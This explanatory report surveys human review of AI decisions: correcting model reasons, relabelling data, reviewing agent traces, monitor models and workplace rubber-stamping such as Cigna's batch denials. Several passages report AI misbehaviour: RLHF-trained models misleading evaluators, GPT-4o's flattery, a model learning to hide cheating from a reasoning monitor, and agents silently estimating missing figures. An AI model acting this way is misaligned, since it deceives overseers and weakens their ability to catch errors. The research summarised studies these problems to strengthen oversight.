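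When a reviewer changes a decision, the model gets little information about why the original was wrong. From one corrected claim, it could just as easily learn the wrong lesson, such as that stolen cameras are a sign of honesty. A hundred corrected claims would probably point to renewals, but only if the data records when each rise happened.

Relabelling a supporting item can change more than one decision. If the handler discovers that claim C in the earlier five-neighbour vote was legitimate and changes its label, the result flips from fraud to legitimate, and decisions on other claims near claim C may change too. An incorrect relabelling can affect other decisions in the same way.

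### Turning a corrected reason into training examples

CAIPI, a method from *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018), was an early way to make a model learn from the third kind of correction. It repeats these steps:

1. The software picks a case, typically one the model is unsure about.
2. The model predicts a label.
3. An explanation program called LIME makes many small changes to the case, records how the predictions change, and estimates which facts mattered most.
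4. The reviewer sees the case, the prediction and those facts. If the prediction is wrong, she gives the right label. If it is right but LIME lists a fact that should not count, she marks that fact.
5. For each marked fact, the software makes copies of the case in which only that fact is different. The copies keep the original label.
6. The software adds the case and its copies to the training data and retrains the model.

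For the claim in the opening example, CAIPI would record the label "legitimate" but would not use the note about renewals, because it collects corrected reasons only when the prediction is right. Suppose instead that a woman raises her cover at renewal, reports a stolen watch a week later, and sends a photograph of it taken from a shop's website. The system correctly flags the claim as fraud, but LIME lists the recent rise in cover as the main reason. The handler confirms the flag and marks the rise as irrelevant. CAIPI then makes, say, three copies of the claim, all labelled as fraud, with the last rise eight months, fourteen months and three years before the theft.

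Suppose the training data contains 100 claims. Of the 40 with a recent rise, 30 are frauds (75%), and of the 60 without one, 6 are frauds (10%). The handler corrects ten claims like the one for the watch, which adds ten frauds with a recent rise and 30 copies without one, also labelled as frauds. Now 40 of the 50 claims with a recent rise are frauds (80%), compared with 36 of the 90 without one (40%). The gap has narrowed from 65 percentage points to 40, so the rise is less useful to the model for predicting fraud.

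The correction has two side effects. It raises the share of frauds in the training data from 36% to 54%, which could make the model flag too many claims overall. The insurer could offset this by correcting legitimate claims as well or by giving the copies less weight. The copies also weaken the evidence from mid-year rises, which the handler considers useful. To avoid that, the data would need a separate entry for rises at renewal that she could mark on its own.

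Teso and Kersting tested the copying step on 70,000 small pictures of clothing, each with a grey patch in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the patch depended on the type of clothing, but in the test pictures it was random. A network trained on the original training pictures relied on the patch and classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one copy of each training picture, with the patch in a random shade, raised this to 82%. With more copies, accuracy exceeded the 85% achieved by a rival method that penalises the network during training for relying on the patch.

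In this test, software made all the corrections, including a perfect one for every training picture. People would have to make tens of thousands of corrections to do the same. Real reviewers will also mark some facts wrongly and overlook others, and Teso and Kersting suggest giving the copies less weight when such mistakes are likely.

Another simulation shows why it is useful to correct a model's reasons as well as its labels. Its images followed two rules, one about the colours of the corner pixels and the other about the colours of three pixels in the top row. Every image satisfied both rules or neither, so the model could not learn which rule was intended from correct labels alone, however many it had. With corrected reasons, a classifier designed to rely on few features could learn the intended rule, but a more ordinary classifier kept using both rules and hardly responded to the corrections.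 An insurer that adds a correction to the training data therefore still has to check that the model's behaviour has changed.

CAIPI lets the reviewer remove a fact that should not count, but not add one the model has missed. *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions* (2023) extends this approach so that the reviewer can correct the contribution of any fact.

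### Relabelling the examples behind a decision

CINCER, from *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021), helps people find wrong labels in both new and old data. When a new example $x$ arrives with a label $\tilde y$, the software compares the probability that the model gives to its own prediction $\hat y$ with the probability it gives to that label:

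$$\mu = P(\hat y \mid x) - P(\tilde y \mid x).$$

If the difference exceeds a threshold (0.2 in the tests), the software flags the label as suspicious. It then uses influence functions to find the past example that most supports the model's prediction. A person sees this example next to the suspicious one and can relabel either or both.

Suppose a handler records a claim as legitimate, but the model gives it an 85% chance of being fraudulent. The difference between the model's probabilities for the two labels is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, so the software shows her the past claim labelled as fraud that most raised the model's estimate. She opens the file and finds that an earlier handler labelled it as fraud only because the customer had stopped answering letters. Her label for the new claim is right, and she corrects the old one, which had no basis. If the software had only asked her to double-check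 the new claim, the wrong label that caused the disagreement would have remained.

Teso and colleagues randomly corrupted 20% of the labels in five datasets and simulated the person who corrected them. CINCER found about 75% of the wrong labels it encountered, compared with about 50% for other methods. About 5% of its questions involved no wrong label. The researchers replaced the standard influence calculation with a more stable approximation because the standard one ranked the past examples unreliably.

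This method detects random errors most easily because they conflict with the correct labels around them. If earlier handlers had labelled nearly every claim with a rise at renewal as fraud, the old labels would be consistent with each other and the software would be unlikely to flag them. It might even prompt the handler to reconsider her correct label and show her another mislabelled claim as evidence. Teso and colleagues suggest checking groups of past examples over several rounds, but did not test this.

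Influential examples can also show which parts of the training data deserve more weight. *HILDIF* (Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) presents a method that shows people the training texts that most influenced a prediction and asks how similar they are to the case. It then adds variants of the texts people find similar, which gives those texts more weight in the next round of training. The method was tested on BERT, an early language model, which had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models often rely on whether the two sentences share words instead. Zylberajch and her colleagues report that HILDIF reduced such problems and helped the models handle unfamiliar text.

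The method depends on people judging similarity by the right features. A handler who has not thought about renewals would probably rate a proven fraud with a recent rise as very similar to the current claim, and her feedback would reinforce the mistake.

A later method, *InfFeed* (2024), uses influence functions to pick which of another program's labels people should check. All these methods are harder to apply to large language models, because influence estimates for those models are less reliable.

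### Correcting a language model

Retraining a large language model after every correction would be slow and expensive. The insurer could instead add the handler's note to the instructions the model receives with each claim. The note would take effect immediately and be easy to remove. The handler could also specify in it that renewal rises don't count and mid-year ones do, a distinction that CAIPI's copies lost.

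The model may overlook one note among hundreds, or apply it too broadly and ignore all rises. The insurer can check for this by comparing decisions with and without the note, as it would after any other update. It could also store corrected claims and show the model the most similar ones each time, though these may not be the relevant ones.

### Why people miss the fault

All these methods assume that the reviewer can see what is wrong. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) tested this on nine graduate students who had experience with similar models. The researchers altered a set of film reviews so that certain irrelevant words, such as common first names, indicated whether a review was positive. They trained a model on the altered reviews and showed each student ten new reviews that it had misclassified. The students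 had to work out which words had caused the errors, and could type in their own text to test their guesses.

| Help given | Planted words found | Texts tried | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 min |
| Highlighted words in the misclassified review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 min |
| Influential training reviews with highlighted words | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 min |

When the students saw only the influential reviews, they mostly gave up early. A long film review contains hundreds of words, and nothing on the screen showed which ones made it influential. Highlighting those words helped a great deal, although the exact percentages are unreliable with only nine people.

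Examples helped people in the heartbeat and income experiments described earlier, but their task was to judge one case. Finding a fault in the model is harder because the reviewer has to notice what several cases have in common. The claims handler did this with three short claims, but she might not have managed it with three forty-page files. An interface that asks for corrections should therefore mark the details that made each past claim influential.

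Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling software that recognises animals. The testers saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and heat maps of the pixels that mattered most, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Some models had planted faults, such as mislabelled training pictures, partly erased settings, or a reliance on the background instead of the dog.

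The testers firmly rejected most of the faulty models, but mainly because they predicted the wrong breeds. They were less certain about the model that relied on the background. Most noticed that the heat map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet the model's median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the type of heat map, and some testers still recommended it. The model without faults received a median rating of 3 or 4.

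So people may see that a reason is wrong and still not act on it. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have paid little attention to the heat maps because they felt able to judge the breeds themselves. People might rely on the heat maps more in an unfamiliar field.

Teso and Kersting got a more encouraging result from a questionnaire. They told 17 students the rule for classifying some tiny black-and-white images, then showed them a model learning from examples. Without explanations, 6 of the 17 believed the model had learned the right rule. When the same predictions came with explanations that matched the rule, 11 did, and when the explanations pointed to the wrong pixels, only 2 did.

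These students could recognise a wrong reason because they knew the right one, whereas Pezeshkpour's students had to discover the fault. A claims handler is somewhere in between, because she knows that missing receipts are suspicious but may never have considered whether renewals matter.

### When lay users adjust a loan model

Some systems let people change the model's weights directly. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022), an overview of the field, describes an email sorter called EluciDebug. It showed users which words separated work emails from personal ones and let them raise or lower each word's importance. EluciDebug helped users understand the system and adapt it faster.

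Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, tried a similar design on loan decisions. Their model, trained on real loan data, approved foreign applicants 0.718 times as often as citizens. Under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 indicates discrimination. The 388 participants needed no special knowledge of lending and had 20 minutes to explore 300 decisions. They could compare similar applications, mark decisions as fair or unfair, and drag bars to change how much each fact in an application counted.

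Participants seemed to notice the problem. Of the decisions they judged, they marked about 24% as unfair for foreigners and 16% for citizens. When Nakao and colleagues applied the average of the participants' suggested weights to the applications, the ratio rose from 0.718 to 0.814, just above the threshold.

Individual corrections were much less reliable. Of the 230 people who suggested changes, 115 raised the ratio, to 0.91 on average, and 115 lowered it, to 0.63. The two groups differed in the weight they gave to facts such as credit risk and the type of loan, but not significantly in the weight they gave to nationality itself. Those other facts apparently affected foreigners and citizens differently, so someone who adjusts their weights for sensible reasons can make the model less fair without realising it.

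The participants never saw the effects of their changes, because the researchers applied them after the study. Showing the new ratio after each change might have prevented many of the harmful ones. The ratio is only one measure of fairness, and it doesn't measure whether the additional borrowers would repay their loans. Still, the even split between improvements and harm is a strong reason not to feed one reviewer's correction directly into a model. An insurer could collect corrections from several handlers, test them on past claims with known outcomes, and keep those that reduce errors.

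### Training on the reviewer's approval

The simplest way to use reviewers' verdicts is to reward the model whenever they accept its decision. This requires no extra work from reviewers, but the model may learn to produce whatever they accept. With $p$ for the system's accuracy, $u$ for underreliance and $d$ for the detection rate, as before, the approval rate is

$$R = p(1-u) + (1-p)(1-d).$$

Training can raise $R$ by making more decisions right or by making wrong decisions harder to detect. One extra percentage point of accuracy raises approval by $d-u$ points, so the gain depends on how much more often reviewers reject wrong decisions than right ones. In the first invented table, $d$ was 50% and $u$ about 13%, so the gain would be 0.37 points. If $d$ fell to 13.6%, the blocking rate in Anthropic's study, the gain would be practically zero, but a one-point fall in the detection rate would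 still raise approval by 0.1 points.

The second screen in that example raised approval of the same decisions from 83% to 94%, partly because reviewers caught fewer errors. A model that writes its own explanations could also raise approval without making better decisions, by learning which explanations reviewers accept. Unlike Ardent, which only orders explanations, it could also invent new arguments and leave out inconvenient facts.

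Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard method in which developers train one model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to give answers that the first model rates highly. Human evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the evaluators judged the models' answers correct more often, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and 18.3 on the programs.

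Researchers who reviewed the experiment's code in 2025 reported serious bugs that had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The formula still creates the incentive, but how strongly it affects models under ordinary training is less certain than it first seemed.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had kept this tendency in check. Small trials before the release suggested that users liked the new version. Users were rating conversations rather than checking decisions, and the ratings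 may not have been the only cause because OpenAI made other changes at the same time.

The problem remains when software replaces the human reviewer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to check another's written reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. When they also penalised the reasoning that the monitor flagged, the monitored model learned to cheat without mentioning it. If an insurer penalised its system for every reason a handler marked as wrong, the rise in cover could similarly disappear from the explanations but still affect the flags.

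It is safer to reward decisions that later evidence confirms, such as a completed investigation or a successful appeal, and to keep some reviewers' verdicts out of training as an independent check. If approval rises after training while reviewers catch fewer seeded errors, the model has probably become more persuasive. The seeded errors should include explanations written by the newly trained model, because the old model's explanations would not test whether the new ones make errors harder to spot.

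## How does review work when an agent has taken many steps?

So far, the insurer's system has made one decision about each claim. An AI agent instead plans a task, uses tools such as a web browser, and acts step by step until it has a result. Suppose the insurer gives the whole theft claim to an agent. The agent opens the policy, reads the letters, looks up what a used camera and laptop cost, and drafts an offer of £3,900. The page with the laptop's price doesn't load, so the agent estimates it. The claims handler sees a finished letter with a plausible figure, and would have to search the record of the agent's steps to discover the estimate.

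### What a trace contains

The record of an agent's steps is called a trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studies the traces of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Each trace begins with the plan and ends with the final answer. In between, it has a line of text for each action, often with the agent's reason, and a summary of each group of actions. A second panel shows screenshots taken at regular intervals, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.

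Reading all this takes a long time. If the claims agent takes 60 steps and the handler spends 15 seconds on each, she needs a quarter of an hour, which may be longer than she would need to price the items herself. But skipping steps is risky. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{60} \approx 45\%.$$

Agents correct some of their mistakes, and some other mistakes don't affect the result, so fewer than 45% of the final answers would be wrong. The handler still can't tell whether a step matters until she has read it, and later steps may depend on it, as in the mathematics solutions described earlier.

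The text in a trace can also be false. In one Magentic-UI session, the user believed a log that listed three items added to a restaurant order, although the basket in the browser held only two.

### After-Action Review

One way to make a long record manageable is to give the reviewer a fixed procedure. The US Army devised the after-action review to debrief soldiers after training, and researchers at Oregon State University adapted it for AI agents. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, describe the procedure in seven steps:

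1. A facilitator explains the setting.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. For each decision, the facilitator goes over what should have happened.
4. The reviewer identifies what did happen.
5. She describes why it happened.
6. She writes down what she has learned from that decision.
7. After the last decision, she draws general lessons from all of them.

Khanna and colleagues tested the review procedure on an agent that played a version of the strategy game StarCraft 2, with up to 40 rounds of decisions. Participants knew this kind of game and looked for faults in the agent's reasoning. Everyone could see the game and a full explanation of that reasoning, but only some followed the procedure. On average, those who did were almost six times as likely to find a given fault, and a larger share of the faults they reported were real.

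This is a very large effect, but a sixfold improvement on a low rate can still leave many faults undetected. The explanation also came from the agent's own search through possible moves, so it was probably more faithful than the reasons a language model writes. The procedure needs a facilitator and several steps for every decision, so an insurer could use it on a small sample of traces or after a serious mistake, but not on every claim.

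### Small errors in long traces

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. In the first, participants ran three Magentic-UI tasks at once, because people often leave an agent working while they do something else. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, so the failures below are joint failures of the person and the agent.

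| Task | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a certain restaurant in the basket | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The most common error in the aquarium task was the same as in the invented claim. Six times, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

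Some choices had no single right answer. Ticket prices varied by day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which also affected the price. The researchers did not count such assumptions as errors unless the participant had specified something different, so the failure rates would be higher under a stricter standard.

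Many participants looked mainly at the final answer or opened the trace only if the answer seemed odd. This saves time, but it can miss an estimated ticket price, because a plausible estimate doesn't seem odd. Others had doubts but didn't pursue them. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not using the official website.

### Why a sensible process is persuasive

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter versions of the trace by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation version justified the answer in a short text with underlined phrases that opened screenshots. A specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, with a tick beside each requirement that the agent had apparently met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying a museum membership wouldn't bring guests.

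Participants, eight of whom had also been in the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They could also say they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. The full trace was always available.

| | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
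| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

The order of the three designs is less certain than it looks in the table. The percentages in the first column represent 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements, and they cover only two wrong answers per design. Each design also had its own tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to spot. Users of the specification took longer and consulted the full trace eight times in total, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations.

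People who accepted wrong answers most often said the agent's process was reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical", which may well have been true. A good plan for the aquarium task is to find the ticket prices, add up four visits and compare the total with the price of the passes. The plan looks the same whether the agent read the youth price on a web page or made it up. Under the belief formula from the beginning, evidence that is equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong should leave the reviewer's estimate unchanged, but these participants treated the plan as evidence that the answer was right.

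An outline of the process can expose a missing step. One participant caught an error because the agent had never checked whether the people who wrote some reviews had children, which the task required. If the agent took the right steps but did one badly, the reviewer has to look at that step.

Participants also accepted wrong answers because the screen contained evidence. One explained that it showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Another noticed that citations lead the reviewer along the path the agent took, even though other websites might give a different answer. That participant especially liked the list of assumptions because it showed what else the agent could have done.

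### Faster review, more confidence in missed errors

The third study tested a new interface based on the specification with 12 new participants. Each requirement now had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found enough information, or a red cross if the agent had found that it was not met. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot in the trace and highlighted them. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

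The paper reports differences as Hedges' $g$, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much the individual results vary:

$$g = \left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\frac{M_1-M_2}{s}.$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two averages, $s$ is the standard deviation of the two sets of results combined, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of results. The term in brackets is a small correction, because differences tend to come out too large in small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

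For example, when people accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.64 with the original trace. The difference is 1.18 points and the standard deviation is 1.34, which gives 0.88. With 11 ratings on each side, the correction multiplies this by 0.96, so $g$ is 0.85. (The rows for all answers in the table below use a version for paired results.)

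| | Original trace | New interface | Hedges' $g$ (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People found errors about 40 seconds faster and were about as accurate as before, but they were more confident when they missed one. The study was small, and the interval for the time saved includes zero, so the speedup could be due to chance. The interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes zero.

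The paper does not report the detection rate, but readers can calculate it from the published averages. People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the original trace and the same number with the new interface. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from right answers, of which people rejected two with the original trace and none with the new interface.

Participants' confidence was also a worse guide to whether they were right with the new interface. With the original trace, participants who accepted an answer were much more confident if it was right (5.05) than if it was wrong (3.64). With the new interface, they were about as confident in right answers (4.71) as in wrong ones (4.82). Sending the least confident approvals to a second reviewer would have caught some errors with the original trace, but probably very few with the new interface.

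Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks misled reviewers. The ticks came from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reviewer still saw a tick. An insurer could reduce this risk by basing the ticks on a separate check, such as whether the laptop's price appears on a page that the agent opened.

The test may also have hidden a benefit, because many participants did the task again themselves on the web, which would narrow any gap between the two interfaces. Some of them said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. However, the researchers wrote all the highlights and requirements by hand, and software that generated them would make mistakes.

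### Tests that pass on faulty code

Software developers can run an agent's work as well as read about it, which ought to make errors easier to find. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment that pointed out the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the tests. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions.

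One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose it.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The researchers also traced how far each person's checking went:

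| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without going through these stages.)

The paper concludes that participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, which is true of 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix. For the other nine, they produced the evidence but misread it five times and failed to repair the code four times. They missed the largest number of defects at the earlier stage, when they did extra checks that had little to do with the task's requirements, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code.

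Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the defects they failed to fix. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for defects they missed. These ratings worked best when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks, because people used the scale differently. Instead of asking reviewers how sure they are, a team leader might therefore learn more by asking whether they checked this case more or less carefully than usual.

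People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent defects that they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they did not fix. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing code. But successful reviewers also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second three. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks more often exposed the defect. Practice may explain some of the improvement. An obvious failure also seemed to help, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The latter result comes from only six people, so the evidence is tentative,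 though it fits the earlier evidence that people search less carefully when errors are rare.

These were short exercises with planted defects, and the fix rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. Participants also had little reason to care about the code. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more in serious work.

### How developers oversee agents at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents in their jobs. Twelve of them worked for the same company as the researchers, Microsoft. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

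- Before giving the agent a task, they limited what it could do, for example by listing files it must never delete.
- They drafted a plan with the agent and divided the work into small pieces.
- They occasionally watched the agent work.
- They reviewed the result.

Most developers interviewed in July and August 2025 never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the few who did only glanced at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. If so, not monitoring agents could become a problem as they take on longer work.

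Reviewing the result was difficult for two reasons. The developers hadn't written the code, so they understood it less well than their own, and there was a great deal of it. Each time they asked for a correction, they also felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something else. They coped with four shortcuts:

1. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
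2. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
3. They skimmed the code and summaries for anything that looked wrong.
4. They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

The first two shortcuts are the mistakes observed in the Magentic-UI and Python studies. The second is sounder if a person has carefully reviewed the tests, as several developers pointed out. The fourth removes the check where the reviewer is least able to notice a problem. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

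Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their reports were similar. As in the used-car experiment described earlier, agreement helps only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

The developers used these shortcuts for only some of their work. One read and approved every line of code for serious work because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype he needed only for a demonstration. This is sensible and fits the account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people check when the likely loss justifies the effort. But interviews can't show how many errors got through, and on a busy day developers may not review code the way they say they do.

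### The argument that agents wear down their overseers

Some researchers think the problem will get worse as people use agents more. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies build and deploy agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. Their argument has several parts:

- Agents produce more information than people can follow, and produce it too quickly.
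- The user has to get her own work done and supervise the agent at the same time.
- Repeated requests for permission cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.
- People who hand over a task practise it less, so they gradually lose the skill they need to spot errors in it.
- Developers train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could teach later models to produce work that careless reviewers accept.

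The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the fourth point in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important moments and interfaces that help users regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. They want employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue, and give them enough practice to keep their skills.

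The evidence for approval fatigue is fairly good. In the Anthropic study of permission prompts described near the beginning, testers became much less likely to block a dangerous command as a session went on. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker. Some of it comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and from self-reports. In the Python study, people who often gave agents long tasks were no worse at fixing silent defects than people who seldom did. But the study measured only 36 people, once each, so it could easily have missed a slow decline.

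The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that people can't follow everything an agent does, but don't have to. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the developers' shortcuts as necessary adaptations and point out that much oversight happens before the agent starts. For example, a list of files that the agent cannot delete still works when the user is tired. Small tasks with clear tests also leave less to review. On this view, people should save their attention for the few choices that need it.

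This reply is convincing for harms that someone can name in advance. It works less well for the estimated laptop price, because nobody would think to forbid the estimate. A person or a program still has to find that choice in the trace and show it to the handler.

### Letting another model read the trace

A monitor is a language model that reads an agent's trace or its finished code and picks out choices that a person should check. This lets the person review a long trace item by item. The claims handler would see "the agent estimated the price of the laptop", open the step where this happened, and then ask for the next finding.

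Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to measure how well monitors do this for software. It has three parts, with 100 examples in each:

- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted several requirements from the description of a program. The monitor has to find the choices in the code that the description no longer settles.
- In SilentSwap, they changed five behaviours in a program without making its existing tests fail. The monitor has to find and explain the changes.
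- FeedbackTrace uses real conversations between developers and coding agents. The researchers cut each one just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor has to identify the choice that led to the objection and the evidence for it.

FeedbackTrace comes closest to a reviewer's needs because a real user decided what was worth raising. However, it leaves out choices users would have objected to if they had noticed them.

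Sun and colleagues tested eight models, first with the original material and then with an aid that organises it. For a trace, ordinary software with no language model splits the text into pieces and records where each came from. It groups each request with the agent's actions and response, then arranges these groups by task. The monitor reads the organised version, and each of its findings points back to the original text.

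| Part and measure | Best score, original material | Best score, organised material |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: finding unspecified choices | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| SilentSwap: explaining what changed | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace: finding at least one piece of the right evidence | 0.55 | 0.61 |

All scores run from 0 to 1, but they measure different things, so they can be compared only within a row. Two other language models graded the first two measures, and software computed the third by matching the evidence exactly.

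Even the best monitors failed to find the right evidence in 39 of the 100 real conversations. They also did worse on longer conversations, where reviewers need them most. For three of the models, the average score on FeedbackTrace fell from 0.67 on the shortest third of the conversations to 0.42 on the longest third. Organising the material raised the score on the longest third to 0.53. The measure doesn't penalise a monitor for listing irrelevant evidence, and a monitor that flagged too much would cause the reviewer fatigue it was supposed to prevent.

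Sun and colleagues then added the organised review to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks adapted from real problems. In one, data reserved for testing a model had leaked into its training, so an apparent improvement was false. In another, checks of a connection to an outside service passed because they reused a stored response and never contacted the service. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five cases with the review and in none without it. These five chosen examples show that the method can work, but not how often it does.

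None of these tests measured whether people make better decisions when they see a monitor's findings. The third Magentic-UI study is a reason to measure this before relying on it. A short list of findings could reassure a handler as a column of green ticks does, even if the monitor missed the choice that mattered. SilentSwap suggests a way to measure this. An insurer could seed errors in finished agent traces, changing one step in each so that the result still looks normal, then count how many of the errors handlers catch with and without the monitor.

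Similar tools exist for studying many agent runs at once. Docent, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, uses language models to summarise, search and group traces, so a researcher can describe a behaviour, such as cheating on a test, and look for examples. Inspect Scout, which works with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect testing software, runs automatic scanners over sets of traces and lets users compare the results with labels from human readers. These tools are better suited to validating a system than to deciding a single claim. Comparison with human labels is essential for validation because it shows how many problems the scanners miss.

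## What does human review achieve in workplaces and public services?

Claims handlers and social workers have queues of cases, managers and rules, which can affect their reviews more than the interface does. In experiments, participants usually have time to check a decision, and no manager objects if they disagree with it. Few organisations publish how long their reviewers take or how often they overrule the system, so the best evidence comes from leaked documents, government statistics, a software fault and a randomised trial.

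### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna, an American health insurer, made a list of the tests and treatments it would cover for each diagnosis. Its software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and a company doctor signed the denials. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

ProPublica investigated the system with another news outlet, The Capitol Forum, and reviewed internal Cigna documents. According to the documents, the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one said that a batch of 50 took 10 seconds.

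Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. Two of its members later sued in California, according to The Hospitalist, and Cigna called their lawsuit "highly questionable".

Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each, or the full-time work of more than 70 doctors for those two months. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the system's development, said that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. An ordinary review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims were worth. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

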